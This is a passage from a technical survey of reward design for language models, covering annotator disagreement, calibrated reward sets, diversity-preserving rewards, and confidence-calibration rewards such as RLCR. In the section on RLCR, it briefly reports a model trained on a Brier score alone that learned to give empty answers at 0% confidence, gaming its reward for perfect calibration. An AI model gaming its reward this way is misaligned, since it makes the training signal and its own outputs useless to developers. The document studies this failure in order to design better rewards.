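A small set of functions can be enough. Halpern and colleagues prove that, however many annotators there are, some set of on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ functions has a calibration error of at most $\varepsilon$. A simple version of the argument is to pick $k$ annotators at random and use one reward function for each. If a share $p$ of the population prefers a reply, the share in the sample has a variance of $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The expected calibration error is therefore at most $1/(4k)$, so at least one set of $k$ functions has an error no larger than that. For an error of 0.01, equivalent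 to a typical gap of 10 percentage points, 25 functions are enough.

This proves that a good set exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even when there is only one prompt and every true share is known.

They also prove that developers can remove extreme reward functions with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful with realistic numbers. Even in the dataset where annotators agree most, of the four they use, a function that always matched the majority's choice would disagree with 16% of annotators. Starting from a calibration error of 0.01, any setting of the theorem that can identify an outlier in that dataset allows the error to rise above 0.25, the most that always guessing 50% could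 produce.

In practice, the reward models in the set are trained one at a time. The first learns to match the share of annotators who preferred each response, and each later one learns to correct the remaining error. The experiments used up to eight models per dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B. On new prompts, sets of two to four models had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

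That single function is easy to beat, because the test treats it as predicting 100% for the reply it prefers. On a 60–40 split its squared error is at least 0.16, while a constant guess of 50% has an error of 0.01. The constant guess has the lower error whenever the average majority share is below 75%. That share was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so on data like these, two reward functions that always preferred opposite replies, and so predicted 50%, would also have beaten the single function. The results on the other two datasets, with averages of 76% and 84%, are more meaningful. A Bradley-Terry model with soft labels would have been a stronger baseline, since it can predict 60% directly.

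Halpern and colleagues also checked whether their reward models represented different preferences. Each model ranked 100 replies to each of 50 new prompts, and the rankings differed considerably. But random rankings would differ too, so this is weak evidence that the models had learned distinct points of view. The researchers ranked replies instead of training separate policies, so the experiment doesn't show that such policies would reproduce the annotators' shares.

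Even perfect calibration on pairs doesn't show which replies people like best. If half of a population ranks reply A above B above C and the other half ranks them in reverse, every pair splits 50–50 and B is nobody's favourite. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half ranks B above A above C and the other half the reverse, but then B is the favourite of half the population. A calibrated set could match either population, so its policies could give B half the time or never. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit of pairwise data. To learn people's favourites, developers would have to ask annotators to rank several replies or pick the best of them.

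### Representing disagreement or avoiding it

A developer who knows which replies divide people can use that knowledge to avoid them. Suppose ten people rate three replies out of 10:

| Reply | Six of the raters | The other four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6.6 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

A method that represents the disagreement gives both A and B some probability. Choosing the reply with the highest average always selects A. A large enough penalty for disagreement always selects C, so neither group gets its favourite reply.

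Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, apply such a penalty without retraining the model. The model writes several candidate replies, and the method picks the one with the highest value of

$$V=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\beta R}\bigr],$$

where $R$ is a rater's score and $\beta$ here sets the aversion to low scores, not the weight of a KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, reply A has a value of 3.9, B of 3.5 and C of 6. A variant considers only the candidates whose value is close to the highest and returns the least controversial of them.

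In an evaluation with several raters per reply, the variant raised the average rating from 7.56 to 8.08 and reduced the average spread from 0.67 to 0.55. On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, the rating rose from 7.62 to 8.34 and the spread fell from 1.00 to 0.65. Avoiding controversial replies therefore doesn't have to make the average user less satisfied.

These measures don't show whether the chosen replies omitted a minority's view or whether readers could tell that the question was contested. The penalty will favour a candidate that explains both sides if everyone finds it acceptable, and the text will then show the disagreement. But if the only uncontroversial candidate avoids the question, the chosen reply won't mention the disagreement at all. Fang and colleagues also found that penalising a reply's spread led to better choices, but they evaluated those choices with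 another reward model that gives each reply a single score, so they could not measure a loss of viewpoints.

A reward can also be uncertain because the reward model is unreliable, and then a penalty makes more sense. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful reply scores 8, while a long one full of bold text and buzzwords gets a mistaken score of 20. The four replies in the group average 9, so GRPO, which compares each reply with the others in its group, discourages the useful reply and strongly encourages the bad one. Pan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range for each score, and they give replies with wide ranges less influence on training.

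The reward model's predicted range for a reply can widen because the model is unfamiliar with that kind of reply or because the annotators it learned from gave similar replies very different ratings. Reducing the influence of these replies guards against errors in the first case but can suppress contested answers in the second.

Zou and colleagues face the same difficulty when they don't have several human ratings. They write several slightly different versions of a reply and measure how much the reward model's score varies across them. This variation had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after controlling for average reward and length. It is useful for finding contested prompts, but it also reflects the reward model's sensitivity to wording.

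### When a split vote is not a split opinion

All these methods assume that annotators' choices express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many do not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about and often form a preference on the spot, influenced by the wording. Annotators may also misread a task or interpret a word such as "helpful" differently.

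The researchers looked for annotators who had rated the same or very similar material more than once, on a scale of up to 100 points. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participants from many countries, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, 36% did. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" answered with a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor, which differed only in wording, at 100 and 0.

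Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the same annotator gave clearly different ratings to identical exchanges. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 a preference formed on the spot, 4 a problem with the measurement, and only 1 a genuine but unsettled view. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, the proportions don't describe annotations in general.

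Random answers can make a consensus look like a divided population. If 80% of annotators choose at random and the other 20% all prefer A, the result is a 60–40 split. A soft label would record this as real disagreement, and a pairwise-calibrated set would include reward functions that prefer B, although nobody does. Asking the same people again would help distinguish the two situations, because those who chose B at random would choose it again only half the time, while those who prefer it would nearly always do so.

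This also explains how most disagreement could be something other than annotation error, as Zhang and colleagues found, even though many individual answers are unstable. We can't tell from a single round of votes whether an annotator would give the same answer again. But at least some disagreement is systematic. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated the same replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic replies.

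Removing inconsistent annotators is risky. In PluriHarms, it changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the others also removes many of the more permissive judgments. The scale may partly explain this difference, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

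Forcing annotators to choose can also create disagreement among people who would accept either reply. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three replies to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts, at least two replies had majority support. In one example, about the year of Malaysia's independence, both 1957 and 1963 can be acceptable answers, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963. As with the Canadian prime minister, the best reply gives both answers and explains the difference.

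The study shows that people often accept more than one reply, but the number of prompts with at least two majority-supported replies is not evidence that different groups support different ones. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies. If each judgment had been independent, with that chance of acceptance, about 86 of the 107 prompts would have had at least two such replies, almost exactly the number observed.

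Even reliable votes measure only the annotators' uncertainty. Suppose ten annotators look up the capital of Mauritania and all prefer the reply that names Nouakchott. The soft label is 100%, the same as the majority label, and every function in a calibrated set prefers that reply. If the model gets such questions right only 60% of the time, none of these labels will teach it to express doubt, because they record how many annotators preferred each reply, not how often the model is right.

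## Training a model to keep several answers

A model can learn how often it is right only if its reward is based on checked answers. But rewarding correctness alone favours giving the most likely answer every time. Researchers have therefore changed the reward so that models also keep less likely answers, either by varying the answer between samples or by writing several answers in one reply.

### Subtracting the model's own probability

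*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who may have appendicitis or a kidney stone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 such patients have identical records, and 70 have appendicitis and 30 have a kidney stone. A model names one diagnosis per patient and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward is 0.7 for "appendicitis" and 0.3 for "kidney stone", however often the model already gives each answer. Without a KL penalty, training therefore ends with the model answering "appendicitis" for all 100 patients.

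A small change to the reward leads to a 70–30 split instead. The model still gets 1 for a right answer, but training subtracts the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer, right or wrong. If the model answers "appendicitis" 90% of the time, the average reward for that answer is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, while the average for "kidney stone" is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so training makes "kidney stone" more common. At 70–30, the average reward for both answers is zero, and the probabilities stop changing.

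Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give a short proof that this reward trains calibrated probabilities, and credit the observation to the author of an open-source program. Let $p_a$ be the model's probability for answer $a$, and let $c_a$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE, the basic method for this kind of training, samples an answer and changes the model's weights to make it more likely, in proportion to the reward. A negative reward makes the answer less likely. When the model gives answer $a$, the update is the reward times $\nabla\log p_a$, which equals $\nabla p_a/p_a$. The model gives that answer with probability $p_a$, which cancels the division, so the average update is

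$$U=\sum_a (c_a-p_a)\,\nabla p_a.$$

Now take the Brier score, added up over all the options, $B=\sum_a (p_a-c_a)^2$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla B=2\sum_a (p_a-c_a)\,\nabla p_a=-2U,$$

so the average update is half the negative gradient of the Brier score. For any one patient, the score is lowest when the model is certain of the right diagnosis. Averaged over a hundred patients whom the model can't tell apart, it is lowest at 70–30.

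Matching the shares in this way lowers accuracy, as it did for the forecaster who said "yes" only 80% of the time. A single sample from this model is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, compared with 70% for a model that always says "appendicitis". A developer can avoid this loss by giving users the most probable answer, which is right 70% of the time, instead of a random sample. The share of samples that give this answer measures the model's confidence in it.

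The result holds only if the model can't tell the cases apart. If a question recurs in training with the same answer each time, the model can memorise that answer, and the reward then pushes the answer's probability towards 100%. Ideally, the model learns which kinds of question it tends to get wrong and stays unsure about new questions of those kinds.

The experiments with this reward used decision models, which return a probability for each option on a fixed list and write no text. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, used it on a model with 1.4 billion parameters after a short supervised phase. Accuracy on about 10,000 decisions was 71.7%, against 72.0% with ordinary supervised training, a difference that could be chance. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) reports 62.3% accuracy with this reward on a sentiment-rating task and 62.4% with a plain correctness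 reward. Subtracting the probability therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when the model picks its top option.

Antunes and colleagues don't use the reward for their own model. When a developer knows the right answer to every training question, training directly on a scoring rule reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. Reinforcement learning is useful when feedback covers only the answer the model gave. For example, if a legal office sends a letter to the wrong department, it finds out that the choice was wrong but not which department was right.

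A chat model that reasons before it answers has no ready list of probabilities for its possible answers, so training would have to estimate each probability from how often the answer appears in a group of samples. Each sample counts towards its own answer's frequency. Suppose training also subtracts the group's average reward, as GRPO does, but makes none of GRPO's other adjustments. The patients' 70–30 split would then settle at about 73–27 with groups of 16 and at 90–10 with groups of four. Groups of two would remove the correction entirely, because two identical answers earn the same reward and two different answers each have a frequency of one half.

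### Matching the annotators' split

In ordinary RLHF, nobody checks the answers, and the available evidence is which replies people prefer. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, proposed an early way to carry those preferences through to the policy. Their method, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. The objective becomes

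$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,[\,r(y)-\log\pi(y)\,],$$

which is highest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. If the reward model has learned a 60–40 preference exactly, the best policy keeps that split. A KL penalty with $\beta=1$ can count the majority's opinion twice, but preference matching can't, because it leaves the reference model out.

But the reference model also keeps the text readable. Without it, a sensible reply that scores 10 points higher than each of a million meaningless ones would be about 22,000 times as likely as any one of them, but together they would be about 45 times as likely as the sensible reply. For real language models, Xiao and colleagues use a conditional version of the method, adapted to natural text. By their own measure, it matched human preferences 29% to 41% better than standard RLHF on models from the OPT and Llama families.

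Preference matching also needs a reward model whose score gaps reproduce the annotators' splits, which rules out one trained on majority labels.

### Raising the reward of rarer answers

When two answers earn the same reward, a KL penalty keeps whatever proportions the reference model gave them. GX-Chen and colleagues, whose analysis of this problem came up earlier, change the rewards so that the best policy gives every good reply the same probability. Their method is called MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation). It counts a reply as good if its reward reaches a threshold, and picks as an anchor $z$ the good reply in the batch with the highest reference probability. Every good reply $y$ then gets the reward

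$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\,[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)].$$

The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar R(y)/\beta}$. The new reward cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so every good reply is equally likely. For the model that solved a maths problem by a familiar method 45% of the time and by an unusual one 5% of the time, the unusual method would get a bonus of $0.1\ln 9$, or about 0.22, at $\beta=0.1$. The target split between the two methods would then move from 90–10 to 50–50.

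At $\beta=0.001$ the bonus is only 0.0022, and a policy that uses one method every time scores 0.0007 below the 50–50 target. This is the same small difference that made ordinary training vulnerable to drift, so MARA changes the target without strengthening the incentive to reach it.

The target also gives each acceptable reply equal probability, so an answer that can be worded in more ways gets more of the samples. If one answer has ten acceptable wordings and another has two, the first gets 83% of the samples.

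GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a task where wording hardly matters. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 and gave both the same reward. With ordinary rewards, all but one run collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the original model favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often, and the replies were just as likely to be valid.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model, using a high percentile of each batch's rewards as the threshold. GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality. The chat results support the claim about quality better than the one about diversity:

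| Training | Reward from a second reward model | Distinct kinds of reply | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The counts of distinct replies have standard errors of about 0.25, so the gain with reverse KL could easily be noise. The gain with forward KL is more convincing. Neither version restored the semantic diversity of the untrained model.

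### Dividing by the answer's frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) attributes the loss of variety to common answers getting more training. In the maths example, the familiar method appears in nine times as many samples as the unusual one. Both are correct, but training reinforces the familiar method nine times as much, which widens the gap between them.

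Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse to a single answer is inevitable, even when answers earn equal rewards and regardless of the KL penalty. Their equation doesn't support a claim that strong. How much training changes an answer's probability depends on how far its reward exceeds the average, so if every answer earns the same reward, the probabilities don't change. The gap between equally good answers widens only while the model still gives some worse ones. A KL penalty also changes the objective, and the best policy under it keeps equally good answers in the same proportions as the reference model.

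Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the probability of the answer. The average update then becomes

$$\sum_a p_a\,\frac{r_a}{p_a}\,\nabla\log p_a=\nabla\sum_a r_a\log p_a.$$

If exactly one answer is right and earns 1, maximising this sum is the same as minimising the logarithmic penalty from text prediction, which is a proper scoring rule. Dividing by the probability therefore gives 70–30 for the hundred patients, as subtracting it does. If several answers are right, their shares become proportional to their rewards, so two correct solutions to a maths problem get 50–50.

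Proportional shares make sense only if zero reward has a definite meaning. Adding one point to both diagnoses' rewards raises them from 0.7 and 0.3 to 1.7 and 1.3, which changes the split from 70–30 to 57–43. The Bradley-Terry model fixes only the differences between scores, so a learned reward model has no meaningful zero. The method therefore suits checkable answers better than human preferences. It also doesn't work directly with PPO, which uses learned estimates of value instead of counting outcomes.

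Training estimates each answer's probability from its frequency within a group of samples, so the developer must be able to tell when two replies give the same answer. This is easy in HypoSpace, the benchmark Sinha and colleagues used for language models, because each problem has a known, finite set of hypotheses that fit the evidence, such as all the causal graphs consistent with a few interventions. The table shows what share of the valid hypotheses the trained models produced.

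| Task | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, averaged over five runs. But the result for causal graphs comes from the best of the 15 combinations of group size and frequency floor that the researchers tried on that task. The floor stops very rare answers from receiving enormous rewards. Groups of four reached only 17.6% recovery, barely better than GRPO, which is consistent with the difficulty of estimating probabilities from small groups. Larger groups didn't consistently help. With the same floor, recovery was 43.9% for groups of 16, 25.6% for groups of 32 and 42.2% for groups of 64.

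The molecule design results from Sinha and colleagues are harder to interpret. On a task called ALL-AMIDE, inverse probability scaling found 1,478 good molecules, while REINVENT, an established method, found one. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and quality threshold, it found 5,433. The number of molecules tested can't explain this difference, because REINVENT found its first 100 good molecules within about 1,430 tests in the runs by GX-Chen and colleagues, but hadn't found 100 after 5,000 tests in those by Sinha and colleagues.

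### Matching a chosen distribution

Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, let the developer choose the shares. For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies, a classifier sorts them into categories, and the reward depends on how the group's frequencies compare with the target. The researchers, who work at Meta, derive a reward from each of four measures of distance between distributions. Suppose the target is 60–40 and the model currently gives A 90% of the time:

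| Distance measure | Reward, with target share $P^*$ and current share $P$ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | $P^*-P$ | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Forward KL | $P^*/P-1$ | −0.33 | +3.00 |
| Reverse KL | $\log P^*-\log P$ | −0.41 | +1.39 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\log\frac{P^*+P}{2P}$ | −0.09 | +0.46 |

The squared-difference reward has the same form as correctness minus probability, but it uses a known share instead of a checked answer. An earlier method, GAPO, used this reward with equal shares as the target. With this reward, the correction never exceeds the target share, however rare B becomes. The forward KL reward grows without limit as B disappears, so each rare sample of B has a much stronger effect.

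Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to solve maths problems in a mix of five human languages and to write programs in a mix of five programming languages. One target divided the replies equally among all five languages, and the other divided them equally among three and excluded the other two. The original model nearly always chose English or Python, so the researchers first used supervised training to teach it to use all five.

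When rewarded only for correctness, the model drifted towards Chinese on grade-school maths, Spanish on competition maths and Python on programming tasks. The random drift described earlier may explain why the language differed between the two maths sets, although differences in accuracy between languages could also contribute.

All four versions came close to the equal shares in maths. The median Jensen–Shannon divergence was below 0.008, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. The target with excluded languages was harder to match. Reverse KL reached about 0.006 on all three datasets, while squared difference ranged from 0.022 to 0.095.

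Accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with the correctness reward alone. Some of this loss is probably because the second target excludes Python and C++, the model's best programming languages. Kulkarni and colleagues can't separate that effect from lower accuracy within each language, since the model also chooses which problems to solve in which language.

The method can lose a category permanently. If a language falls to 2% of replies, 72% of groups of 16 will contain no replies in that language, so none can be rewarded. Once all 16 replies use the same language, they all receive the same reward for matching the target, and subtracting the group average cancels that reward. In some runs, a language that the target included fell below 2% of replies.

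A separate experiment used prompts closer to ordinary questions, asking for one of five equally valid answers, such as the name of an ocean. When the prompt listed the options, the divergence on new prompts ranged from 0.047 to 0.200, depending on the reward and target. Without the list, it ranged from 0.141 to 0.429, and at least 9.8% of the replies were not among the five answers. Users rarely list the possible answers, so the results without the list are the better guide to everyday use.

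Every experiment used the same target for all prompts, but the method doesn't require this. A developer could set the target to the annotators' split on each question, so that a 60–40 disagreement stays at 60–40 during policy training. New questions come without a target, so the model would have to predict the split itself, which the experiments don't test.

### When a share of samples expresses doubt

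These methods can produce the same split for different reasons. The table compares the splits they produce in two invented cases, assuming training reaches its target. In the first, A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and the model starts at 50–50. In the second, both answers are always right, and the model starts at 90–10.

| Reward | Right 70% and 30% of the time | Both always right |
|---|---|---|
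| Correctness with a KL penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | 98–2 | 90–10 |
| Correctness minus probability | 70–30 | 50–50 |
| Preference matching, if annotators recognise right answers | 70–30 | 50–50 |
| MARA, $\beta=0.1$ | 98–2 | 50–50 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 70–30 | 50–50 |
| MaD-RL | The chosen target | The chosen target |

MARA produces variety only among answers that reach the threshold. When the model is uncertain which of two answers is right, only one of them earns the reward each time, and MARA favours the more likely one as strongly as ordinary training does. It is useful for stories, proofs or hypotheses, but it doesn't preserve uncertainty about facts.

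Both answers in the right-hand column are always right, so a share of 50% there is not the probability that an answer is right. Someone who sampled the model repeatedly and treated the frequencies as confidence would wrongly conclude that the model was uncertain about both. Frequencies measure factual doubt only when exactly one answer can be right. On a question of opinion, equal shares can also mislead, because they give a view held by 5% of people the same weight as one held by 95%.

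A suitable reward therefore depends on the type of question, so the developer has to know the type before training. Correctness minus probability requires a way to check each answer and an estimate of how likely the model was to give it. Preference matching requires accurate preference shares, and MaD-RL requires categories and a target. MARA and inverse probability scaling both require a definition of a good answer, and inverse probability scaling also requires a way to recognise the same answer in different words.

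### Several answers in one reply

A practical weakness of all these designs is that a user who asks once sees only one answer. Puri and colleagues at MIT instead train a model to list several answers in the same reply. In their method, Multi-Answer RL, the model must give $K$ different answers after a single stretch of reasoning, and it earns one point for each answer in the accepted set. A separate reward for the correct format discourages repeats.

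If the model can give two diagnoses, it can list both appendicitis and a kidney stone for each of the hundred patients and earn the point every time, so it no longer gains anything by dropping the less likely one. Training may still make repeated samples identical, but each reply will contain both possibilities.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on three tasks. In medical diagnosis, the model had to name conditions from a reference list of plausible diagnoses for a patient. In trivia, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer a question. In coding, the model wrote three versions of a short Python program. They compared each model with one that was trained to give a single answer and then sampled three times.

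| Task | Correct answers per set | Accuracy of the first answer | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.62 → 0.79 | 50% → 42% | 1,191 → 677 |
| Trivia with missing evidence | 0.17 → 0.27 | 19% → 19% | 1,466 → 544 |
| Coding | 0.98 → 1.35 | 29% → 49% | 512 → 235 |

(The paper's formula divides the number of correct answers by three, but the coding values exceed 1, so the figures must be counts there. The other results also make more sense as counts.)

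The diagnosis model therefore found more of the plausible conditions, but its first diagnosis was correct less often. That loss seems to come from writing a list rather than from the new reward. When Puri and colleagues prompted the single-answer model for three diagnoses without retraining it, its first-answer accuracy also fell to 42%. Its average number of correct diagnoses rose only to 0.67, so most of the gain in coverage came from training.

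Both measures improved in coding, perhaps partly because the baseline was weak. It scored 29%, which is low for a model of this size on basic tasks. The count of different programs also overstates how different they are, because any two programs with different syntax trees count as distinct. In the paper's example of three varied solutions, two convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in where they store the intermediate results.

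### Putting a probability on each answer

A list shows which answers are possible but not how likely each one is. Puri and colleagues therefore train another version that states a confidence $q_i$ for each answer $a_i$. With $c_i=1$ if the answer is in the accepted set and 0 otherwise, its reward is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}c_i-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2.$$

The second term is a Brier score averaged over the list. It extends RLCR, a reward for single answers. For the hundred patients, listing appendicitis at 70% and a kidney stone at 30% earns 0.79 on average. Listing the same two at 100% and 0% earns 0.70.

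The formula also discourages the model from padding the list with answers it knows are wrong, even though it doesn't penalize a wrong answer given 0% confidence. An answer with probability $p$ of being right adds $p-p(1-p)/K$ on average if the model states that probability. This amount is positive and rises with $p$, so the best list contains the $K$ most likely answers.

On diagnosis, adding the Brier term reduced the first answer's expected calibration error from 0.16 to 0.01, while coverage and accuracy hardly changed. But the stated confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a user could learn from it how reliable first answers are in general but little about which ones to distrust. The first answer was right 43% of the time, and always stating 43% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.245, barely worse than the trained model's 0.24.

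A diagnosis counts as correct if it appears on the reference list of plausible conditions, so a confidence of 40% in tuberculosis estimates the chance that tuberculosis is on that list. It doesn't mean that 40% of such patients have the disease. Because the list can include several diagnoses, their confidences can correctly add up to more than 100%.

The trivia task had the opposite problem. Each question had one right answer, and the model's three answers included it less than 30% of the time. The confidences should therefore have added up to less than 30% on average, but the model tended to make them add up to 100%. The first answer's calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained with RLCR to give one answer and its confidence. The model could in principle have learned that lower totals earn more reward, but Puri and colleagues found that it didn't. So a list of probabilities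 can hide the possibility that none of the answers is right. An entry for "none of these" might help, if training scored it like the others.

When people disagree, the probabilities in a reply can describe how opinion is divided instead of how likely each answer is to be right. SHALA-LLM rewards a model for predicting the distribution of annotators' labels. If six in ten readers think a comment is annoyed and four in ten think it is angry, the best prediction is 60–40, and every user can see the split. The training labels must preserve the disagreement, because majority labels would teach the model to predict 100% for "annoyed". With the Brier score, even one label per comment, from a randomly chosen annotator, can teach the model the right shares on average, provided it sees enough similar comments.

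## Rewarding stated confidence that matches accuracy

When a question has a right answer, a developer can ask a model to state how likely its answer is to be right, check the answer, and score the two together. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

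$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

The first term is the usual reward for correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score. At 80% confidence, the reward is 0.96 for a right answer and −0.64 for a wrong one.

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right. Its expected Brier score is $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

$$p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the average reward is highest when $q=p$, and an honest report then earns $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For the hundred patients with identical records, "appendicitis, 70%" earns 0.49 on average and "kidney stone, 30%" earns 0.09. A diagnosis that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0.

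Without the correctness term, the diagnosis that is certain to be wrong would be the best choice, because its Brier score is a perfect 0. Damani and colleagues tested this by further training a model, already trained for accuracy, on the Brier score alone. The model learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

### Why other penalties fail

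The logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work as a replacement for the Brier score here. The reward would be $c+c\ln q+(1-c)\ln(1-q)$, and an honest report would earn

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

on average. At $p=0.6$ this is about −0.07, which is less than the 0 that a certainly wrong answer earns with 0% confidence. A model would do better to give up on every question that it has less than a 65% chance of getting right.

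An absolute-error penalty, which makes the reward $c-|q-c|$, fails because it rewards the model for exaggerating, as it did the forecaster earlier. The expected reward is $(2p-1)q$, so the best report is 100% when $p$ is above 0.5 and 0% when $p$ is below 0.5. A report of 0% earns zero reward whichever answer the model gives.

The table compares the expected rewards when the model reports whatever confidence pays best.

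| Chance of being right | RLCR | Logarithmic penalty | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding the first problem. At any confidence $q$, the penalty for a right answer may exceed the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for being correct. For the Brier score, the difference is $(1-q)^2-q^2=1-2q$, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic penalty, it is $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0, so no fixed reward for correctness is large enough.

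Absolute error can still work if training averages several outcomes first. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, object that DCPO, a method by Ma and colleagues (2026), is not a proper scoring rule because it uses an absolute difference. But DCPO compares confidence with a smoothed measure of accuracy. If a model gets a question right in six of ten attempts, the distance from 0.6 is smallest at 60% confidence, whereas the average absolute error against single outcomes would be smallest at 100%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* compares the methods on maths problems and reports a lower ECE for DCPO (0.122) than for RLCR (0.145).

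### RLCR in practice

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Training used no KL penalty.

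They then tested the model on 1,000 questions with both relevant paragraphs present. ECE was 0.03 and accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% for ordinary RLVR. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the stated confidence also helped identify wrong answers, though not reliably. Always stating 62% confidence would have given a Brier score of about 0.235. RLCR did better, at 0.21.

On six other question sets, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense, the average ECE was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after RLVR and 0.21 after RLCR. Ordinary training (RLVR) made calibration worse and RLCR made it much better, though an average gap of 21 points between stated confidence and accuracy is still large.

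Part of the difference could come from the prompt, because only the RLCR model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues tested this by giving the RLVR model the same instructions. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

Other groups, including Lee and Lee (2026) in *RL-ARC*, have since repeated the comparison with different models and training data. The table gives the RLVR result first and the RLCR result second.

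| Test | Accuracy | ECE, same subject | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths (Damani and colleagues) | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 62.7% → 61.8% | 0.36 → 0.23 | 0.29 → 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths (Lee and Lee) | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
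| Distilled Llama-8B, maths (Lee and Lee) | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.53 → 0.28 |
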